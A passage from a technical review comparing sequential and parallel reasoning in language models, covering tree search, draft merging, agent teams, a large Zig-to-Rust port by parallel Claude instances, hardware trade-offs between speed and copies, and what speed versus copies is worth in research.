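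| Wang and colleagues | Criticism followed by a rewrite | Majority vote | Computation | Voting ahead for reasoning models |
| Sharma and Chopra | Attempts that build on earlier ones | Independent attempts | Number of attempts and limit for each | Sequential ahead |
| McFadyen and colleagues | One agent run | Ten agent runs | Total tokens read and written | Ten runs ahead at large budgets |

The budget per attempt is the explanation with the most direct support. McFadyen and colleagues varied it while keeping the models and tasks the same, and found that the better method changed as the budget grew. Ma and colleagues saw a similar reversal for single attempts, where skipping the exploration helped below about 3,000 tokens and hurt at 3,500. The budget per attempt plausibly explains Sharma and Chopra's results too, but this is an inference.

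The form of the sequential work probably matters too, but none of the five studies compared several forms on the same model and tasks. Zeng and colleagues tested why brief continuations fail. Over the whole series of revisions, models corrected an initially wrong answer in fewer than 10% of cases. R1-Distill-32b kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time. QwQ did so only 32% of the time, but it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that outside criticism distracts a reasoning model from a good line of thought, which they call "reasoning drift", but they didn't test this.

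The most direct evidence that training matters comes from image generation. In *UniT*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) used about 12,000 examples of step-by-step correction to train a model that can both interpret and produce images. By revising its own images, the trained model matched best-of-n with 2.5 times less computation, and it could keep revising for more rounds than the training examples contained on average. Without this training, the model couldn't check its images properly, and their quality fell quickly over successive rounds. Similar training may explain why newer language models gain less from splitting, but those models differ in many other ways.

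McFadyen and colleagues used the same models and basic agent design on all five benchmarks, so differences between the tasks clearly affect the result, but it is less clear which differences matter. Splitting helped most on the two benchmarks without tools or a lasting environment, and they suggest that it works when a task allows many separate approaches. These two benchmarks also used a model for grading, and a run on them needed far fewer tokens to produce a useful answer. The study didn't run the same questions with and without tools, which would help to separate these factors.

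## Search and divided work: methods that combine the two

A system can combine one long chain of reasoning with separate attempts. It can branch where several approaches look plausible, drop the weak branches, merge the results of the rest and continue in a single thread. External software can impose this structure, or a model can learn through training to divide its own reasoning. Teams of agents apply the same idea to whole projects.

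### The critical path

The waiting time depends on the critical path, the longest sequence of tokens that the model has to generate one after another before an answer is ready. In the tree below, a model writes a plan and starts three approaches, A, B and C. A scorer then drops C, and the model finishes A and B and compares them.

| Part | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 300 tokens | – |
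| Approach A | 400 | 900 |
| Approach B | 600 | 500 |
| Approach C | 500 | Dropped |
| Final comparison | 200 | – |

The total is 3,400 tokens. If A and B can each continue without waiting for the others, the critical path runs through A and has 300 + 400 + 900 + 200 = 1,800 tokens. If the scorer has to compare all three first stages before any approach continues, A waits for B, and the critical path grows to 300 + 600 + 900 + 200 = 2,000 tokens. Approach C adds 500 tokens to the total but does not lengthen the critical path in either case.

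The critical path leaves out the time a model takes to read merged text. Reading is much faster than writing, but it still adds to the total work.

### Search over partial answers

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, so it completes even attempts that went wrong in the first line. Tree search can abandon such attempts early because it scores partial solutions, usually with a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual steps. The simplest version, beam search, extends a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. Monte Carlo tree search follows one promising path to its end, uses the result to update its estimates for earlier steps, and starts again. *Breaking the Reward Barrier* (2026) explains that the pure form generates a single chain per iteration, so its critical path is long.

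Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced a method called REBASE, short for "reward balanced search", that extends many branches at once:

1. The model writes N versions of the first step, where N is the number of solutions wanted.
2. The process reward model gives each partial solution a score R.
3. The software subtracts any finished solutions from the budget and divides the remaining budget B among the partial solutions. Number j receives W_j = round(B · e^(R_j/T) / Σ_k e^(R_k/T)) continuations.
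4. The model writes these continuations, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are N solutions.

The constant T sets how strongly the method favours high scores. If four partial solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 and the budget is four continuations, a T of 0.2 gives them three, one, zero and zero. A T of 2 gives them one each, and the search becomes four independent attempts.

On MATH-500, REBASE scored 46.8% with 32 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, while independent sampling scored 45.5% with 256 solutions and nearly seven times as much computation. Both methods chose the answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. With a 34-billion-parameter model, REBASE scored 49.2%, while independent sampling scored 46.7% and used 1.7 times as much computation. REBASE's advantage came from the harder problems. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than independent sampling at every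 budget, and many of its solutions were unfinished.

These compute figures seem to leave out the scorer. They match the compute used by the 7-billion-parameter model alone at about 280 tokens per solution, but the scorer had 34 billion parameters, so it would need almost five times as much compute to read the same tokens. Counting the scorer would hardly change the ratio between the two methods, because both used it. But it would make both look much less favourable compared with a plain majority vote, which needs no scorer.

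The models also predate long reasoning. A reasoning model can abandon a bad step on its own, and Wang and colleagues found that with such models, majority voting mostly beat elaborate methods (see the last section).

Search depends more on its scorer than best-of-n does, because it acts on the scores at every step. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, concludes that the success of any search algorithm depends on this scoring. If only one branch is sound and the scorer has a 5% chance of wrongly dropping it at each step, the branch has a 60% chance of surviving ten steps and a 21% chance of surviving thirty. Keeping more branches reduces this risk but takes more computation. According to *ETS* (2025), REBASE keeps more varied branches than beam search and is more accurate for the same computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reduces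 computation at steps where the model has little uncertainty. It doesn't change the scores, so a misleading score still misdirects the search.

### Merging drafts and repairing them

A system doesn't need a step scorer if the model can read several complete drafts and write a better one. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called Parallel-Distill-Refine. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel, then condenses them into a short summary of agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open questions. The next round starts from only the problem and this summary, so the model's input doesn't grow from round to round. The last round produces one draft, which is the answer.

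One of their configurations uses eight drafts, then four, then one. If every draft has 4,000 tokens and every summary 500, the model writes 53,000 tokens in total, but the critical path has only 13,000. Merging also takes compute, since the model has to read 48,000 tokens of drafts to write the two summaries.

Madaan and colleagues report that merging parallel drafts yields gains of 11% on AIME 2024 and 9% on AIME 2025 over a single long chain with the same sequential budget, which they define as the tokens read and written along the path to the final answer. The waiting time is roughly equal, but the parallel drafts used much more total computation, so the result doesn't show that merging would beat a single chain given the same total number of tokens.

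A merge can also lose the correct answer, so Madaan and colleagues plot an upper bound for a system that always passes on a correct draft if there is one. They also found that models anchor on earlier attempts. When every draft starts from the same summary, the drafts share its mistakes and lose the main protection of independent sampling. Recursive self-aggregation had a similar problem in tests by Rance and colleagues. Training may help, since reinforcement learning on the same cycle of drafting and summarizing added about 5% on both competitions.

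When a model writes programs, test results can guide its revisions. In S*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) start with 16 independent drafts and have the model revise each one up to twice. Before each revision, the software runs the draft on the public examples and gives the model the outputs and error messages. To choose among the results, the software groups programs that behave alike. A model then writes inputs intended to distinguish two groups and picks the better program after seeing what each one outputs.

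The table gives the share of 511 LiveCodeBench problems that three models solved.

| Model | One attempt | Vote among 16 | One draft, two repairs | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 51.7% | 61.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 62.1% | 67.3% | 59.3% | 76.3% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 69.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 85.7% |

S* won easily, but it can write 48 programs per problem, while the vote uses 16 and the single line of repair uses three. The repairs seem to have helped reasoning models little. In a separate test with eight drafts, two rounds of repair raised QwQ's score only from 72.6% to 74.2%, and the benefit generally levelled off after two or three rounds. Repairing a single draft lowered QwQ's accuracy, perhaps because a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, repaired the reasoning models' programs.

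### Models trained to split their reasoning

In the methods so far, software decides when to branch. Mahankali, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Divide-and-Conquer CoT*, published in January, trained a model to decide for itself. It first reasons in one thread, as a "director", until it has found subtasks that don't depend on each other. It then describes a task for each of three workers, which are copies of the same model. Each worker reads the problem and the director's text but not the other workers' reasoning. When all three have finished, the director reads their work and either answers or starts another round. With one round, the critical path is

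|S₁| + max(|W₁|, |W₂|, |W₃|) + |S₂|,

where S₁ and S₂ are the director's text before and after the split, W₁ to W₃ are the workers' texts, and the bars denote length in tokens.

Mahankali and colleagues started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite some of its correct solutions into the new format, then trained the model on 3,411 of these examples. This taught it the format but significantly lowered its accuracy, and about a third of its responses still used no workers. They then trained it further with four stages of reinforcement learning. The reward was highest for a correct answer in the right format and was reduced for responses with a long critical path.

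The two goals conflicted during training. On problems that the model always solved, its responses differed only in length, so these problems trained it to be brief at the expense of accuracy. Mahankali and colleagues removed these problems after the second stage and later raised the limit on the critical path from 7,500 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy rose again, but the model also returned to more sequential reasoning.

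| Model on AIME 2024 | Accuracy | Critical path |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.20% | 9,540 tokens |
| Base model with further training to be brief | 39.03% | 6,023 |
| Divide-and-conquer model | 41.87% | 5,974 |

The divide-and-conquer model's critical path was 37.4% shorter than the base model's. Most of this reduction probably came from writing less. Its total output was roughly 7,000 tokens, slightly under 1.2 times its critical path, so about two-thirds of the saving would have remained if the workers had run one after another. The model that Mahankali and colleagues trained only to be brief had almost the same critical path without any workers, though its accuracy was 2.8 points lower.

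On five other mathematics benchmarks, the critical path shrank by 35% to 41%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Accuracy fell most on Minerva Math, and Mahankali and colleagues suspect this is because its problems often need several calculations in strict sequence. They used only a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a more capable one might find better ways to divide a problem. Combining splitting with sampling, by taking a majority vote of three responses, raised the model's AIME accuracy to 46.02%.

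### Agent teams

Dividing a software project is harder because the parts have to fit together. If two files take ten minutes each and one needs the other, giving them to separate agents still takes twenty minutes, plus the time to pass on what the second agent needs to know. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, express the cost of a division P as

T(P) = W(P) + α·C(P),

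where W is the work on the critical path, C is the cost of communication between agents, and α sets how much communication counts. Finer divisions usually reduce W and increase C.

The Co-Coder system first has a model list what each file will define and which other files it needs. It then sets aside the few files that connect to nearly everything and groups the rest so that closely related files go to one agent. An agent can start a file as soon as the files it depends on are ready. Finally, a lead agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent responsible for that part.

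On 18 projects based on real open-source libraries, Co-Coder finished 2.10 times as fast as a sequential version, raised the pass rate by 14.0% and cut the cost by 35%. On ten smaller projects, it was 1.81 times as fast. These times exclude testing. A simpler system that divided the larger projects file by file was 1.56 times as fast as the sequential version but cost 60% more. Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest but produced worse code than the sequential version.

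Parallel agents that share a workspace without coordinating can do worse than a single agent, as *AgentRoom* (2026) found on coding tasks with equal computation. Its software merged simultaneous edits automatically, which gave every agent the same files but didn't make their plans compatible. The gain came from simple coordination, in which agents claimed files before editing them, announced their progress and checked what others were doing.

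More organization doesn't always help. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found no reliable improvement from naming one agent as coordinator, and teams of eight did equally well without one. Making agents communicate through shared files saved many output tokens on one task but added cost on another. Much of the increase in messages on larger teams came from one round of introductions at the start.

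A small change to Amdahl's law shows when a team stops being worthwhile. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) multiplies the number of agents N by an efficiency E, which gives a speed-up of

1/(s + (1 − s)/(N·E)),

where s is again the serial share. If s is 20% and E is 80%, two agents are 1.43 times as fast as one, and sixteen are 3.81 times as fast. Two agents with an efficiency of 40% take 20% longer than one, because N·E is below 1. These numbers are illustrations, and a constant E is probably optimistic, since larger teams usually have more to coordinate.

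The measured benefit of coordination depends on the baseline. *MPAC* (2026) reports a 4.8-fold speed-up from a protocol that lets agents announce their intentions and settle conflicts in parallel. Time lost to waiting and rework fell from 68.65 seconds to 3.02. But in the slower system, a human coordinated the agents one at a time, so the speed-up is little evidence of how a team compares with a single agent.

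### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a striking recent example of divided work. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner reports that he translated it into Rust in 11 days using about 50 automated workflows, with 64 instances of Claude working at once at the peak. The computation would have cost around $165,000 at public prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

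The job was unusually easy to divide. The old program specified what each of its 1,448 files should do, and Sumner kept its structure. The old program's tests, with more than a million checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version too. In each workflow, one instance wrote code, at least two looked for faults in it without seeing the first instance's reasoning, and another applied the corrections.

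Sumner also did serial work before he divided the job. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, had other instances criticize them, and tried them on three files. Any mistake left in the rules would have spread to all 1,448 files.

One early division turned out to be wrong. Rust compiles a program in separate packages that can't depend on each other in a circle, and Sumner's preparation had left some circular dependencies. Claude had to work out where the affected code belonged and reorganize it. This revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the 64 instances then shared.

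The instances also interfered with each other's work. Two minutes into the full translation, one of them temporarily removed uncommitted changes from the shared files, another restored them, and a third discarded changes altogether. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the instances among four copies of the code. Later, a single slow search froze the shared disk for minutes.

Most of the 11 days went into making the parts work together. According to the project's log, the instances added nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May, the first full day, but none of the new code worked. Fixing compiler errors and failing tests took until 14 May. Much of this repair work also ran in parallel, but each stage could start only after the previous one finished, since the tests couldn't run until the program compiled. After the merge, the team found and fixed 19 regressions, one of which came from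 a temporary value that a later phase should have replaced.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun. This supports Sumner's claim that the new version is in use, but not the figures for time and cost. Nobody has published a run of the same port with a single instance, so it is unknown how much of the speed came from using 64.

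## How hardware trades the speed of one model against the number of copies

A set of chips can run a few fast copies of a model or many slow ones, but only within limits. An operator can't simply trade 64 copies for one that runs 64 times as fast, and beyond a certain point, adding chips makes a model slower. These limits come from the steps a chip goes through to produce a token.

### Reading the weights

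A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit in memory beside the processor. The processor has room for only a small part of them, so it has to read them again for every token. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) works this out for Mistral 7B, a small open model with 7.2 billion weights. The processor reads about 7.11 billion of them for each token. The rest are in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the model needs only one row of that table per token.

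Models known as mixtures of experts use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active weights count. If the model writes one token per pass,

time per token ≥ bytes of active weights / memory bandwidth,

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has 100 GB of active weights, spread evenly over eight chips that each read 3.35 TB per second. Together they read 26.8 TB per second, so a pass takes at least 3.7 milliseconds (ms), and the model can write at most about 270 tokens per second.

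The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. If a weight takes up one byte and each chip performs 1,980 trillion operations per second, the eight chips finish the arithmetic for one token in about 0.013 ms and spend more than 99% of the pass waiting for memory.

### Sharing one reading among many copies

Providers use this idle time by running many copies of the model in a batch. Once a chip has read a weight, it can apply that weight to the next token of every copy. In an example from Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), one chip takes 330 microseconds (µs) to pass a single input through 16 large matrices and about 400 µs to pass 256 inputs through them.

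The best batch size is the one at which reading and arithmetic take equally long. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, writes it as

b* = pC/(2B),

where p is the number of bytes per weight, C the operations per second and B the memory bandwidth. For the chips in the example, b* is 295, the same threshold that *How fast can an LLM go* calculates. Up to 295 copies can each write 270 tokens per second, or about 79,000 in total. With 590 copies, each one runs at half the speed and the total stays the same.

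A provider can make each copy faster by dividing the weights among more chips. Twice as many chips read the weights in half the time. If the batch still has 295 copies, each chip serves half as many copies at twice the speed, so its total output doesn't change. If communication between chips took no time, any increase in speed would therefore reduce the number of copies per chip by the same factor.

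### Communication between chips

When several chips share a layer, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next step. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer in a standard transformer. In his simplified model, each message takes about 1 µs, and the number of messages in sequence grows with the square root of the number of chips. At the best batch size,

time per token = 2·L·r·t·(√n − 1) + W/(nB),

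where L is the number of layers, r the exchanges per layer, t the time per message, n the number of chips and W the bytes of weights. The table applies this to the 100 GB model, assuming 100 layers, 295 copies and a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the rate Erdil uses.

| Chips | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second, each copy | Copies per chip | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
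| 4 | 7.5 ms | 0.8 ms | 121 | 74 | 6 cents |
| 8 | 3.7 ms | 1.5 ms | 193 | 37 | 8 cents |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.4 ms | 234 | 18 | 13 cents |
| 32 | 0.9 ms | 3.7 ms | 215 | 9 | 28 cents |

Speed peaks at about 235 tokens per second with 18 chips. With more chips, the extra communication takes more time than faster reading saves, so spending more cannot make a copy run faster on this hardware. Erdil shows that a token at top speed costs about three times the minimum if the number of chips that maximizes speed is large. His formula ignores network bandwidth limits, and a very large group of chips would use a different pattern of messages, with less delay.

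The model's predictions are still fairly close to the speeds of real services. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million tokens, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million. Erdil finds that both speeds are within a factor of two of the maximum his model predicts.

The number of layers affects the top speed because the layers' exchanges have to happen in order. Google's PaLM runs each layer's attention and small network in parallel, which can reduce the exchanges per layer from four to two. In the example, that would raise the top speed from 235 to 359 tokens per second. Halving the number of layers while keeping the same total weights would have the same effect on speed, but it would reduce the model's serial depth in each pass.

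Steinhardt's estimate of the exchange rate was much more optimistic. He calculated that a provider could make a pass k² times as fast by using its chips k times less efficiently. Each chip takes a block of a matrix that is k times smaller in both directions, and the batch also shrinks by a factor of k, so the work per chip falls by a factor of k³. At 1/k of its usual efficiency, the chip finishes that work k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies could become one copy that is 25 times as fast.

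Steinhardt noted that message delays would eventually stop this, but left them out of the calculation. Erdil says the main reason the rule can't continue indefinitely is that these delays grow with the number of chips. In the table, going from 4 to 16 chips halves the output per chip but doesn't quite double the speed, whereas under Steinhardt's rule the speed would quadruple.

### Long chains and stored context

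Copies can share the weights but not their own text. At every token, attention has to read the stored results for everything a copy has read or written so far. Suppose that each token of context takes up 100 kilobytes, and that the eight chips have 640 GB of memory between them. Leaving out communication, each copy can write the following number of tokens per second:

| Copies | With 1,000 tokens of context each | With 100,000 tokens of context each |
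|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268 | 244 |
| 10 | 265 | 134 |
| 54 | 254 | 42 |
| 295 | 207 | Not enough memory |

A single long chain slows down only slightly, but a batch of them slows down a lot because the chips have to read 10 GB of stored context for each copy, in addition to the 100 GB of weights that all the copies share. At this length, each extra copy noticeably slows the others.

If a job has these eight chips to itself, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes about six and a half minutes. Ten parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each together take 39 seconds, because each read of the weights produces ten tokens. On a busy system, other users' requests fill the batch, so this advantage mostly disappears. The long chain still reads an average of 5 GB of stored context per token, compared with 0.5 GB for the short attempts.

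Hardware trends have mostly favoured running more copies of a model over running each copy faster. Wing, an investment firm, estimates in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* that low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times faster from Nvidia's A100 chip to its Rubin generation, while memory bandwidth grew 11-fold. But arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of what chips can deliver. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips.

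### Guessing tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic capacity to speed up a single copy of a model. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens one after another. The large model then processes all these guesses in one pass, as it would a prompt, and computes its own prediction at each position. The system keeps the guesses before the first wrong one, replaces that one with the large model's token, and repeats the process. If the large model picks its tokens at random, a suitable rule for accepting guesses leaves its output probabilities unchanged.

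Suppose each guess is right with probability a, independently of the others, and the small model makes g guesses. One pass of the large model then yields an average of

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1))/(1 − a)

tokens. If a is 80% and the small model needs 5% of the large model's time per token, the gain is:

| Guesses per pass | Average tokens per pass | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
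| 4 | 3.36 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 3.09 |
| 16 | 4.89 | 2.72 |

Making more than eight guesses wastes time, because the later ones are rarely accepted. Even if guessing took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − a), where a is the fraction of guesses that are right. This limit is 5 here, and it would be only 2 if half the guesses were right. Guesses also tend to fail where the reasoning is hardest. A small model can often complete a stock phrase or repeat a formula, but it is much less likely to guess the result of a long calculation correctly.

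Full batches reduce the benefit too. With four guesses, the large model processes five positions per copy, so 59 copies fill the arithmetic capacity that 295 copies would fill without guessing. Each of the 59 runs 2.8 times as fast, but their total output is 44% lower than that of the 295. Guessing helps more with long contexts, because memory fills up long before arithmetic capacity does, and the model reads each copy's context once for all five positions.

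### Chips built for speed

Some companies avoid the memory limit with different hardware. Groq keeps the weights in very fast memory on the chip, but this memory is so small that a large model needs many chips. Cerebras makes one chip from a whole silicon wafer. According to *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Cerebras ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens per second. With 16-bit weights and one token per pass, that speed would require reading 210 TB per second, nearly eight times what the eight chips in the example can read.

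A review appended to *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, probably from late 2024, reports that leading models commonly ran at about 100 tokens per second. Special hardware ran the much larger Llama 405B at about 1,000, probably at a much higher cost per token. Newer models have since overtaken these, and a larger model or a longer context would lower the speeds.

Running a model faster also leaves less capacity on the same chips for other uses. Tom's Hardware, in *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, describes the choice as "fast, big, or cheap — pick two". Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that the most capable models will become more expensive for those willing to pay, while everyday users shift to smaller, cheaper ones.

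### How fast AI could think

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that a model's speed should be estimated from the matrix multiplications it runs in sequence, because nothing useful happens in one tick of a processor's clock. On an A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 µs, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 µs. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 multiplications in sequence, which at 100 µs each gives 20 ms per pass, or 50 tokens per second. Claims that AI could think thousands or even millions of times faster than people sometimes start from clock speeds instead. A processor's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while synapses in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times per second, a ratio of at least ten million.

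That estimate was too low to be a general limit, since ordinary services later reached 100 tokens per second. The estimate assumed that every multiplication uses the chip efficiently. At 4.5 µs each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 ms, close to the 0.7 ms that Steinhardt estimated for a pass of Chinchilla, an 80-layer model.

Steinhardt's figure seems too optimistic for the hardware of its time. He later warned that his final numbers could be wrong by up to a factor of ten. *Before smart AI* compares his numbers with the lowest published time for PaLM, 29 ms per token. PaLM has about 1.5 times as many layers as Chinchilla, so by Steinhardt's reasoning it should have taken about 1 ms per token.

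Comparing a model's speed with a person's also requires a rate for human thought. Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) uses 380 words per minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second. If a model writes v tokens per second and needs c tokens to match one token of human thought, it thinks v/(8.4c) times as fast as a person.

| Tokens per second | Source of the figure | Times human speed if c = 1 | If c = 10 |
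|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | *Processor clock speeds* | 6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | Common speed around late 2024 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1,400 | Steinhardt's estimate for Chinchilla | 166 | 17 |
| 1,500 | Cerebras, Llama with 70 billion weights | 178 | 18 |
| 8,400 | Needed for a thousandfold speed-up | 1,000 | 100 |

c varies greatly between tasks. It may be below 1 when a model writes a competent paragraph at the first attempt, and very large when a model tries dozens of failed approaches to a problem. In an older example, according to a reply to *Processor clock speeds*, chess programs on consumer hardware in 1997 could match the best human players only if they had far more time. c also depends on the human activity used for comparison, since people type far more slowly than 380 words per minute.

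Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was a model five times as fast as a person, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. He thought its owner could raise this to 125 times by paying five times as much per operation. In his forecast, the same chips could do 1.8 million human-years of work in 2.4 months at the lower speed, or 360,000 human-years in three days at the higher one. Specialised chips already generate tokens at the higher speed, though with models much weaker than the one he had in mind.

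A thousandfold speed-up is much harder to support. It would require a pass every 0.12 ms, or 1.2 µs per layer for a model with 100 layers. In Erdil's model, a single message between neighbouring chips takes about that long, and each layer needs several. Speculative decoding might triple the available time, but that still wouldn't be enough.

Different hardware might avoid this. In the forum discussion of *Processor clock speeds*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed building a separate multiplier for every weight, and estimated that such a machine could run about a million times as fast as the brain. By his count, a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. The reply was that signals take time to cross so much silicon, and later layers still can't start until earlier ones finish. The engineer answered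 that many small chips with optical links could keep their high clock speeds, but such links would still add to the time per token.

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests that a programming task which took 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware might eventually take about 10 ms. It proposes, among other changes, fusing layers, building the weights into the circuits and training models to reason in fewer steps. Several of these changes would produce a different, smaller model, and the essay gives no evidence that this model would be as capable. Existing hardware can generate tokens ten to a few hundred times faster, but the speed-up in completed work is much smaller when a model has to reason at length.

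### More thought per task, fewer copies

A developer that has just trained a large model also has the chips to run many copies of it. *Before smart AI* estimates how many. Suppose the model has p weights, generating each token takes kp operations, and training uses m tokens per weight. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, or 3kmp² in total. If training lasted T seconds, the same chips can generate 3mp/T tokens per second. A year of training on roughly a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time would leave capacity for about 23 million tokens per second, enough for nearly 500,000 copies each generating 50 tokens per second.

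*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that longer reasoning reduces the number of copies that can run at once. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per task to match another model's ability, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks with it. The first AI systems to match human workers might then be too few and too expensive to change the economy immediately. They might even cost more than the people they could replace.

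Ord's argument assumes that the number of chips is fixed and that the gains come from computation at the time of use. He also considers the case where developers use long reasoning to produce training data for the next model. If that model learns to reach the same answers with less reasoning, the same chips can run more copies again. His argument is therefore strongest for the period just after a new ability appears.

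Ord adds that one could also describe the change as a hundredfold slowdown rather than a hundredfold loss of copies, since total work per day falls by the same amount either way. A single task slows down only if the extra computation is one long chain, because parallel attempts can finish in almost the same time as one.

Long chains may also reduce the number of completed tasks by more than Ord's factor of 100, because chips generate tokens more slowly when they have more context to store. In the memory example, the eight chips can generate about 69,000 tokens per second in chains of 1,000 tokens but only about 4,500 in chains of 100,000, so they would complete about 1,500 times fewer tasks with the longer chains. The reduction would be smaller for a model that stores less per token or replaces old reasoning with a short summary. If the problem allows it, splitting the 100,000 tokens into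 a hundred attempts of 1,000 would keep the reduction close to a factor of 100.

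## What speed and copies are each worth in research

Whether many copies of a model or a few fast ones would achieve more in research depends on how well the work divides. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the two extremes collective superintelligence and speed superintelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, which summarizes the relevant chapter, describes the first as many smaller intellects that interact and the second as an intellect that does what a human does, only faster. A collective is especially good at work that splits into parts its members can do in parallel. Being able to check each part separately also helps, because otherwise mistakes appear only when the parts are combined.

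The guide suggests that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it can do the parts one after another without dividing the work or passing messages. Ten people searching the internet for one fact may finish only slightly sooner than one person, while a person who worked ten times as fast would need a tenth of the time. A group may have more varied knowledge and approaches, but a fast system could also vary its approach over time.

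A collective can also be slow to react, which matters when time is short. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can respond at once, but the company's planning helps only if it happened months earlier. The guide notes that companies, governments and academic fields are all slower than the people in them. This observation about human organizations is not evidence that teams of AI systems would be as slow.

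### One exponent for parallel work

Economists call the loss from parallel work the "stepping on toes" effect, and they often describe it with a single number, the parallelization exponent λ. The assumption is that N workers in parallel achieve as much as N^λ workers' worth of undivided effort. If N copies each think s times as fast as normal, their combined output is

s·N^λ.

A hundred copies are as good as a hundredfold speed-up when λ is 1, but copies after the first add nothing when λ is 0. The table shows the output from three ways of dividing 900 units of labour, as a multiple of what one copy achieves at normal speed.

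| Arrangement | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at normal speed | 15 | 231 |
| 30 copies at 30 times normal speed | 117 | 456 |
| One copy at 900 times normal speed | 900 | 900 |

For any λ below 1, a speedup is worth more than the same multiple of copies. If λ is 0.4, it takes about 4,900 copies at normal speed to match one copy that thinks 30 times as fast. If λ is 0.8, it takes only about 70.

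The table assumes that an operator can trade copies for speed without reducing total throughput, which hardware doesn't allow. In the earlier example, running the model on groups of 16 chips instead of 4 made each copy 1.9 times as fast but left room for only a quarter as many copies. By the formula, that trade raises output by 11% if λ is 0.4 and lowers it by 36% if λ is 0.8.

The formula also leaves out much of what makes teams succeed or fail. It applies the same λ to the tenth copy and the ten-thousandth, and it assumes an extra copy never does harm, although members of real teams can get in each other's way. It ignores differences in ability or approach between the copies, and it assumes research consists only of thinking.

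### Experiments that thinking can't shorten

A machine-learning researcher often has to train a model to test an idea, and thinking faster doesn't make the training run finish sooner. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 20 of which go to waiting for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast shortens it to 20 + 80/30 = 22.7 hours, a speed-up of 4.4, and the researcher spends 88% of that time waiting. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up from faster thinking can never reach 5.

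This can reverse the order of the three arrangements. The next table shows the same calculation when experiments take up 20% of the time at normal speed and every copy has its own chips for experiments, so the copies never queue.

| Arrangement | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at normal speed | 15 | 231 |
| 30 copies at 30 times normal speed | 17 | 67 |
| One copy at 900 times normal speed | 5 | 5 |

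The single fast copy now comes last because it spends nearly all its time waiting for one experiment after another. If λ is above about 0.44, the 900 slow copies do best. Both results depend on how the experiments run. A fast copy could run several experiments at once if it can plan each one without the results of the one before. The 900 copies need far more computation for experiments than one copy does, so with a fixed number of chips they would have to share them or wait.

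### Five researchers on 30 copies at 30 times speed

In practice, faster thinkers would also change which experiments they run. In March 2024, the research organization Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about this, and it published the results in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewees imagined that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee of their company. In this scenario, the company had enough extra chips to run the copies, and its computation for experiments kept growing at the recent rate.

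The interviewees thought that AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast with 900 times as much cognitive labour. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

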